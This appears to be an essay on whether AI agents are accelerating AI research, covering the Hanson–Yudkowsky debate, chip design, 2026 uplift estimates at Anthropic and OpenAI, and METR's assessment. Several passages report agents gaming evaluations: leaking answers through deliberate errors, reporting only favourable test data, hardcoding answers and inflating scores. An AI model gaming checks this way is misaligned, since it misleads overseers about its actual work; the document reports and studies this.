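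The next day, Hanson offered a real example. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer in California, had proposed using computers to augment human intellect, partly by building tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968, the team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Hanson thought the team had about as good a chance as any small group could get, because it was skilled and Engelbart had understood the use of the century's most powerful invention years before almost anyone else.

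Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson did not think the team had missed some crucial idea, and he doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped it much. In his view, most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better.

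Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were "insufficiently recursive", and gave two main reasons. The first was that the tools sped up only the visible part of thinking. Engelbart had praised cutting and pasting text as an improvement over using a typewriter, but writers would still have to think of good sentences and arguments themselves. If he expected a 20% gain in writers' productivity, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort the typewriter took up, the real gain would be 2%.

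Second, the team did very little of the work its progress depended on. Thousands of engineers elsewhere developed the chips and most of the software. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses, a tool that makes the team 50% more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5%. In the model, the tool raises the productivity of one small part of L.

Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's rough guess that a computer gives people a 10% advantage. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Hanson was probably right about the size of the gain, since General Motors had found in the 1950s that FORTRAN alone cut the cost of a programming job by a factor of 2.5. But Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on the gain being small. He replied that a compiler might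 make itself 50% faster, but only once. He cared only about gains that people could put into making still better tools. In the model, the 10% or the factor of 2.5 is a value of m, while an acceleration depends on θ.

Both explanations account for Engelbart's failure, but they have different implications for AI. If progress needs thousands of small insights from a large community, a small AI team will depend on the rest of the world much as Engelbart did. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind, because such a tool could take over more and more of the outside engineers' work. By his account, Engelbart's failure is evidence about tools that still need people to do the thinking.

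Hanson also raised the more basic objection that many loops of mutually helpful improvements do not lead to accelerating growth. The model is consistent with this, since a loop exists whenever θ is greater than zero, and acceleration needs much more than that. He added that if a process either is or is not recursive, it makes little sense to call Engelbart "not recursive enough". In the model, however, feedback strength is a matter of degree, so a process can be more or less recursive.

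### Computers that help to design computers

Chip design may be the best test case, because engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers, and people have measured the results for decades. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite it as an example of a feedback loop in an earlier technology. They suggest that AI may differ because it could replace people in a growing share of the research.

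The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years (Moore's law). Sustaining this steady growth of about 35% a year took more and more researchers, even as their computers improved. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and two other economists calculated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth per researcher had fallen by about 6.8% a year. They suggest that it may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so much, and each discovery leaves harder ones for later.

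These figures show roughly how far chips were from the threshold. Growth per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, so each two-year doubling needed about 14% more researchers than the one before, even with the help engineers already got from their computers. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a fixed team could have kept up the pace only if each doubling had made its members a further 14% more productive. Any larger gain would have made growth accelerate.

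Even a further 14% for chips with twice as many transistors may be far more help than Intel's engineers were getting. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagined giving them computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not copy the design. He guessed that the time for each doubling would fall from 18 months to about 17. At the 18-month pace, ten years is between six and seven doublings, so his guess implies that each doubling made the engineers less than 1% more productive. He thought that giving them computers from ten years earlier would do just as little harm.

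Yudkowsky was only guessing, and he asked anyone at Intel to correct him. A commenter objected that engineers have to simulate a chip with billions of transistors before they make it, and that the computers of 1998 couldn't run the simulation. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old computers together and that the cost would still be a small part of its budget.

The commenter may have been right that old computers would have slowed the engineers down badly, but that would not make the feedback strong, because better computers can be essential for keeping up the pace of chip design without increasing it. According to *The Curve of Capability*, an essay on the history of computing, designing each generation of chips in the same time as the last takes twice as much computing power. Engineers with computers twice as powerful would therefore finish the next design no sooner than before.

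Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed, and that their factories and instruments sped up as well. Each doubling in computing speed would then double the speed of the research. The first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half. He meant this to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them, and stressed that it was not a realistic forecast. In the model, the two cases correspond roughly to feedback strengths of 0.01 and 1.

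Hanson complained that this calculation left out factors that even the simplest growth models include. The most important omission is probably that ideas get harder to find, but the figures for chips suggest that including this would not have changed the conclusion. If each doubling needs 14% more research than the last but also makes the researchers twice as fast, each one still comes about 1.75 times as fast (2/1.14). The first three doublings would take 18, ten and six months. Given how slowly ideas in chip design got harder to find, growth failed to accelerate because faster chips did too little to speed up research.

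Judging one industry at a time might seem unfair, since compilers, chips and libraries improved one another, and most spread far beyond the people who made them. Burtsev shows that a network of organisations can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. Karpathy's remark that people have been "exploding for a long time" is perhaps best read this way.

Even if research on each technology gets harder, research as a whole might not, because people keep inventing new technologies. Bloom and colleagues tested this possibility by looking at the whole American economy. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had been roughly stable or had even declined, so growth per unit of research effort had fallen by a factor of 41. Their measure of effort is crude, because it counts spending on music, books and films as well as science and engineering,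 and it leaves out research abroad. But if all these tools together had pushed the economy past the threshold, growth should have risen even with constant research effort, but it did not, although effort rose 23-fold.

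## How much are coding agents speeding up AI research now?

In the model of research, a tool's multiplier m is how many times more each researcher gets done with it. Nobody has measured m directly for coding agents. AI companies and outside evaluators published plenty of related figures in 2026, but they describe four different quantities that people often confuse:

- *Code written* is the number of lines that people and agents add to a company's software.
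- *A researcher's output* is the value of everything one person gets done, including planning experiments and interpreting the results. Uplift measures this gain and corresponds to m.
- *A company's research output* is how fast the company finds better algorithms and training methods. It depends on chips for running experiments as well as on people.
- *The pace of AI progress* is how fast the company's models improve. Larger training runs improve them too, even without new ideas.

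A gain usually gets smaller further down this list. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated how much extra code adds to a researcher's output, and Redwood Research has estimated the later steps. Together, their estimates imply that eight times as much code in spring 2026 meant about 2.5 times the output per researcher, 1.7 times the research and 1.4 times the pace of progress.

### Code and code review at Anthropic

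The eightfold figure comes from data that Anthropic released in June 2026. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

The 80% is a share of lines of code, not of work, since an engineer may spend a morning deciding what ten lines should do. As a share of lines, it is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and other programs generated some of the rest. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. The timing of the increase is more informative. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise when Claude could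 run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster once agents could work alone for longer.

Some of the extra code is for work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic did not save four years of labour, though, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

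All this code has created a new bottleneck, because engineers have to review changes before merging them. Anthropic found that human review could not keep up, and cites Amdahl's law as the reason. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change for bugs. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Employees also come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

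### Tests of research skill

Anthropic has also tested how well Claude does research. In the narrowest test, where people set the goal in advance, Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so these results don't imply that a real training run would become 52 times as fast. But the models and the human worked on the same task, and Claude went from below the human benchmark to far above it in less than a year.

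A second project gave the agents more freedom by letting them design every experiment themselves. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked 40-hour weeks, the agents spent about ten times as many hours on the problem.

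However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Optimisers found by automated search also did not transfer cleanly.

Anthropic's third test was about judgement. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

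These were moments when the human was known to have gone wrong, so Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong. The models won only about 20% of those comparisons. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with these scores would win about 42% of comparisons. It would win half only if researchers went wrong about two thirds of the time. The test is good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but it gives no reason to think that Claude generally chooses better than a researcher.

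METR found a similar divide in its latest tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on longer and more open-ended tasks than METR had used before. METR tracks progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic says the time horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, rising from about an hour and a half in March 2025 to 12 hours a year later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the new tests, METR found some capabilities still growing exponentially but models worse at judgement than at coding.

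METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. This is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

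### How much of the work do agents do?

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much research work their agents were doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research that AI performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of Anthropic's AI research by August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

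To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned it a level of automation. The 26% therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution. A systematic bias could make that figure much too high or too low, but it could explain the whole rise since February only if the bias changed over time.

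The share of work that AI leads is also hard to convert into a speedup. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, researchers would get 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much done. The true figure could be higher, because agents also help with the rest of the work, or lower, because supervising them takes time.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Until June, agents had done less total work than people, according to 龙 in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*. At the prices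 OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

These figures, like the six agent hours per employee hour at Anthropic, measure effort. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the count.

Experiments are closer to research output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, and the company warned against attributing the whole increase to agents.

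The largest increases in the output of OpenAI's agents since January were in code for research and infrastructure, technical help and review, and starting, monitoring and debugging experiments. Deciding what to do, or whether to continue a project, made up very little of the output, partly because OpenAI counted tokens (short pieces of text) and a decision takes far fewer of them than a program. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these measures.

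### A researcher's output

Companies have mostly estimated uplift by asking their staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers overestimate such gains.

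METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them.

METR surveyed technical workers and asked by what factor AI raised the value of their work at different dates. The median answers were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. Seven people gave figures of ten or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. The sample is also not very representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

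Redwood Research uses a stricter measure of speedup, asking how many times faster Anthropic's employees would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI. It estimated, with low confidence, a factor of about 1.55 for Mythos Preview, well below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll.

Kwa avoids self-reports by starting from the amount of code. The simplest version of his estimate is

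U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and a guess of 0.5 for β, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI did nothing to speed up the other half of the work.

The formula gives a larger gain than Amdahl's law, which would cap the uplift at 2 if coding took half the time. Kwa points out that if research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers would have had no use for more than twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so either the extra code improved their research or much of it was wasted. As long as researchers spend their time sensibly, the estimate barely changes with how easily code can substitute for other work, and Kwa gets between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions.

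However, agents may use more lines of code than people to do the same thing. METR's 2025 trial suggests that they used roughly 1.8 times as many, though with a wide margin of error. Some code is also barely useful, and people may write it because using agents can be fun. Correcting for the extra lines and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa's central estimate, which others at METR dispute, is about 2.5.

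| Estimate for spring 2026 | Method | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, technical workers generally | Self-reported value | 1.4 to 2 |
| Redwood Research, Anthropic | Judgement | 1.55 |
| Kwa, Anthropic | Inferred from code merged | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's poll of its research staff | Self-reported output | 4 |

### From uplift to the pace of progress

Doubling everyone's output would not double the pace of AI progress. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and if they think of twice as many experiments but have the same number of chips, some of the experiments have to wait. Redwood Research represents this with the formula

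research output = S^0.55 × C^0.45

where S is how many times faster employees work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. If S is 4 and C stays at 1, research output rises by a factor of about 2.15.

Redwood also attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and the other third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. The pace of progress therefore rises by a factor of about ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or roughly 1.75. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of 5.3.

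Anthropic's estimate was far higher. When it released Mythos Preview, the company wrote that a doubling would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it was seeing. That would be about 40-fold if it was seeing a fourfold uplift, as its poll suggested. Redwood says the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eightfold.

The weight given to computing power can explain this whole difference. Redwood considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. The table keeps Redwood's other assumptions and adds a weight of 0.25, which comes close to Anthropic's figure.

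| Weight of labour | Weight of computing power | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 39 |

A modest disagreement about how much chips matter thus becomes a tenfold disagreement about how much faster researchers have to be. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether this explained its estimate, because the company had not published its method. Redwood suggests instead that the poll captured loose impressions. If employees said "four" when the true uplift was 1.5, they might say "forty" when the true uplift was well below forty.

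The dispute is also partly about which quantity has to double. Kwa considers the company's research output and leaves out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs, so his estimate of the necessary uplift, using Redwood's formula, is only 3.5.

These conversions leave out growth in the supply of chips. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which by the same formula would raise research output by a factor of about 1.6 a year (3^0.45) even if agents did not improve. A company that adds chips while its agents improve will therefore speed up more than it would from better agents alone.

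### What METR found inside Anthropic

Anthropic has since let an outside group, METR, examine the pace of progress itself. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). It estimated that progress was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to a summary by the website Globaia. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It estimated that AI was behind 80% of the speed-up, but only as of October 2026, because it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make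 highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) calculate from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. With Redwood's formula, a factor of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 3.7.

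*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would require researchers to find better algorithms two to three times as fast. She gives labour and computing power equal weight, so the uplift has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9. She also accounts for the depletion of easy ideas, which Redwood sets aside. A company that makes progress faster uses up those ideas faster, so its uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks Anthropic may need an uplift of about 10 after several months of this, though she calls the number very uncertain.

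Anthropic's employees informally report an uplift of about 12 from its internal models, and Cotra takes some comfort from how well this matches. But it fits poorly with Redwood's formula, under which an uplift of 12 would nearly triple the pace of progress. With a labour weight of 0.25, the same uplift would raise the pace by a factor of about 1.6, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer. Three things could explain the discrepancy. Chips may limit research nearly as much as Anthropic's spring estimate implied. The easy ideas may be running out, as Cotra suggests. Or the employees may be overstating their uplift about threefold, a large but believable error given that respondents to METR's survey reported speed gains up to twice as large as their gains in value.

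The uplift at Anthropic in October was therefore probably a factor of between 4 and 12. Even 4 is more than three times the factor of about 1.25 that the trials suggest for autocomplete.

Tom Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic could not have doubled its pace through extra labour if computing power limited research as strictly as some economists believe. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of chips will slow research later.

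### How far to trust the doubling

Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's public case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Good benchmark scores may be easier to achieve than the judgement that METR found lacking in its other tests.

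In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR disagrees with Anthropic much less about the number than about how to describe it, and concludes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

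Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That would be a one-time gain rather than faster growth. The case for faster growth is much stronger when the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and Mowshowitz puts the speed-up at about 1.9 on that basis.

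The pace of progress can also double without help from agents. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the best scores began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, ten months before Claude Code existed. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the 2026 doubling comes on top of the earlier one and needs a separate explanation. METR attributes it mostly to AI, but according to Cotra, its reasons were redacted.

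## Do coding agents do something that earlier tools did not?

FORTRAN saved programmers a great deal of work, so a large speed-up does not set coding agents apart from earlier tools. The argument from earlier tools depends on agents resembling those tools in the ways that matter for runaway progress. The table compares them in five ways that seem relevant.

| Tool | Research tasks covered | Who chooses the method? | Does it replace labour? | Do more chips buy more of it? | Does better AI improve it? |
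|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers | Translating programs | People | Yes, coding by hand | No | Hardly, until recently |
| Shared libraries | Standard calculations, such as gradients | People | Yes, deriving them by hand | No | Hardly |
| AutoML | Choosing designs and settings | Software, within limits that people set | Yes, some trial and error | Yes, within those limits | Hardly |
| Code autocomplete | Writing the next lines | People | No, it assists | Hardly | Yes |
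| Coding agents | Most work done on a computer, with uneven results | Often the agent, towards a goal that people set | On some tasks | Yes | Yes |

The clearest difference is that agents can do a wider range of tasks. Each earlier tool did one kind of job, even as it improved. An agent can write a program, start a training run with it, read the error log and plot the results. Chan and colleagues report that research staff at leading AI companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some hand over all of their coding.

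Agents also choose more of the method. In 1957, a FORTRAN programmer who wanted the roots of a quadratic equation had to know the formula. A programmer today can ask an agent for the roots and let it pick a formula, write the program and check the answer. But people still set the goal. Willison's (2025) description of coding agents starts with a skilled person who understands both the subject and the agent's abilities and gives the agent a clear task.

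Earlier tools had the other three properties. Compilers replaced the labour of coding by hand, architecture search used extra chips to produce more designs, and autocomplete improved whenever its language model did. But no earlier tool combined them, and the combination matters for feedback. A better image classifier did not improve architecture search, whereas a company can use a better language model in its agents almost immediately. Chan and colleagues contrast this with better chip designs, which bring no benefit until factories make the chips, often years later.

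### Agents are less predictable than compilers

The best recent case for continuity is that agents are the next layer in a long series of programming tools. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls older programmers who used to check the assembly code their tools produced. Over time they learned to trust it and stopped looking, and very few newcomers learned assembly at all. Dash thinks the same may happen with today's programming languages, with teams writing specifications in ordinary English and nobody reading the code. Rizvi-Martel (2026), in *Agentic Coding*, likewise compares the resistance to agents with programmers' mistrust of earlier layers.

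Backus's group did have to win over programmers who doubted that a machine could write efficient code. But programmers could learn to trust compilers because compilers follow exact rules. A FORTRAN statement has a definite meaning, which the compiler has to preserve. A request in English leaves many decisions to the agent, which lets it choose the method but also makes its output hard to predict.

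Dash's own plan allows for this. Teams would run tests, pay for several versions of the code in case some fail, and make a named person accountable for the human part of the testing. Programmers who use a compiler don't have to do any of this for the machine instructions it produces.

Agents can be very erratic on open-ended work. Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the Meta-Agent Challenge, a benchmark that gave leading AI systems a day to build a working agent. Only five of 39 configurations beat a simple version by a human engineer, and the same prompt could lead to a working agent on one run and a broken one on the next. One system wrote a program that failed on purpose so that its error messages would reveal the answers. Costs are also hard to predict, since spending on identical tasks can vary up to 30-fold.

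Coding agents can exploit gaps in their instructions, which compilers do not do even when they have bugs. This kind of cheating seems to be common when nobody guards against it. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which an agent was asked to improve the scores on 12 tasks from published scientific benchmarks. It gamed the evaluation on five of them, for example by reporting results for only a favourable part of the test data or by writing the answers into the program.

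### Agents as successors to AutoML

Agents that search for improvements are the modern tools most like AutoML. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It keeps a collection of programs, has Gemini language models modify the better ones, runs the new versions and adds those that score well. The search that found the optimiser Lion also evolved programs, but it changed them at random. A language model can draw on what people have written about programming and mathematics, so more of its changes are sensible.

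Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a new rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. The system also made one of Gemini's matrix multiplication routines 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speedup of it could have saved. Optimizing this kind of routine took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

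A year later, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next AI chips. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also suggested compiler optimisations that cut the storage space of software by nearly 9%. Google DeepMind picked these examples itself, and they do not show how many runs found nothing useful.

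AlphaEvolve searches a far wider space than AutoML did, but people still do a lot of the work around it, including deciding what counts as better. Before a run, they supply expert instructions, a first program and an evaluator that scores each new version (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a team used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs in one large run. The team usually built the test environment, did a small run, worked out why the designs did worse on data held back from the search, and then fixed computing bottlenecks in a larger run. The team recommends such systems for problems whose goal can be expressed as one or more numbers.

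Autoresearch, the system behind Karpathy's 700 experiments, is much simpler. An agent edits one training file, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks a single score. It keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it otherwise. Karpathy supplied the original file, the time limit and the score.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent tunes training settings better than classical software. They took 14 settings from Karpathy's file and chose a range for each. The classical methods could change only these settings, while some of the agents could rewrite the whole file. Each method had 24 hours on one GPU, and they ran it three times. The table gives the average best result in bits per byte, which measures how badly the small model predicts text, so lower is better. The original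 file scored about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | The whole file | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | The whole file | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
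| Agent with Qwen3.5, 27 billion parameters | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | The whole file | 0.9910 |

TPE is a statistical method from 2011 that concentrates on settings similar to those that have worked. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the best agent fell short of it, but the gap was only about a tenth of the typical variation between runs, so the result is better described as a tie. Even a tie counts against the view that agents made AutoML obsolete. An agent limited to the same 14 settings did worse than random search, probably because it soon settled on a narrow range of values. The best performer was the hybrid, in which CMA-ES proposed the settings and Claude could override them in 30% of the trials.

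The same results also show that a better language model can improve an agent. With the smallest model, the agent that could edit the whole file achieved essentially nothing, while with Claude Opus 4.6 it matched the best classical method. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, did no better in this role than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, and they may improve the agent further, but no new language model would improve TPE.

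Agents outperformed classical methods in *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which let each try only five configurations on each of 30 machine-learning tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the original settings, and 1 means matching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31, while the best classical method averaged 0.02.

The scoring probably exaggerated the difference, because Huai and colleagues counted each method's last trial instead of its best, and a classical search may use its last trial on a risky guess. The agents also had the experiment logs and a description of the task, which the classical methods could not use. But the two sets of results are compatible, because a language model starts with a good deal of knowledge about training neural networks, whereas TPE starts each problem from scratch. That knowledge helps most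 when there are only a few trials, which makes it useful in AI research, where a single large experiment can be very expensive.

### Can agents leave the search space?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that agents which only adjust numbers within a fixed design would offer little beyond classical tools such as TPE. The harder test is whether they find improvements that nobody had listed as options.

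After finding cheating in their pilot study, Zhong and colleagues rebuilt 20 scientific benchmarks to prevent it. They put substantial human effort into reproducing each published result, dividing the data into fixed parts and keeping the test data out of the agents' reach. They then gave each of four agents eight GPUs for 12 hours per run. On every benchmark, at least one agent beat the best published result, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved the scores by 10.4% on average. Separate auditing agents found no cheating.

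Nearly all of the gains came from routine engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or enlarging the network. The agents were poor judges of novelty, and Claude repeatedly treated a standard way of lowering the learning rate as a creative breakthrough. So far, the agents seem to do what AutoML does, but with more options to choose from.

Zhong and colleagues then gave the agents written advice to read the scientific literature, try bolder ideas and check every hour whether they were only adjusting settings. Claude's average improvement rose to 20.1%. On a task about electricity grids, Claude realised that it could calculate the error from the laws of electrical circuits, without any labelled examples, and rebuilt the training around that calculation. This cut the error by 91%, compared with 64% without the advice. Architecture search could not have made this change, because its search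 space did not include new training objectives. Most of the other gains remained small and came from engineering, and people had to write the advice.

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, comes closer to the feedback that AutoML lacked because it improves a research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve programs for AI research tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including the parts that decide which attempt to build on and what to remember. The rewritten version replaces the old one only if its solutions do better on hidden data at the same cost.

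In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven passed this test. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. In a separate test, the share of cases where the inner agent gamed its score fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that.

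This is impressive for eight days' work, but the loop was only partly closed. People had set the language models, tasks, budgets and rule for choosing winners in advance. The outer agent was always Weco's human-designed one, so none of the improved agents helped find the next improvement.

Srikanth and colleagues tried this in a separate "ignition test". They gave the outer role to an improved agent in three runs and to the human-designed agent in three others, with 50 steps in each run. The improved agent was clearly better at research, but in this test it was not clearly better at improving research agents. The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The improved agent levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, so it may have been faster, but they consider the result inconclusive and say that more runs would be too expensive.

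### "Computing was labor"

Karpathy and Patel disagreed about whether any of this makes AI a different kind of technology. In their 2025 interview, Patel said that the models of the day felt more like compilers than replacements for a researcher. He then asked about AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Karpathy defined as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Patel asked whether a million copies of Karpathy working in parallel would set off an intelligence explosion. Karpathy thought so, but called it "business as usual" because, in his view, the explosion had been going on for decades.

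Patel objected that true AGI would be unlike other productivity tools "because it's labor itself", as if the world had gained ten billion people who could invent things and start companies. Karpathy replied, "Computing was labor." He said that computers had taken over many information-processing jobs and self-driving cars were taking over driving, while economic growth had continued as before. Patel suggested that a machine might produce such inventions faster and faster. Karpathy answered that people were imagining a "God in a box", whereas real systems would do some things well, fail at others and spread gradually.

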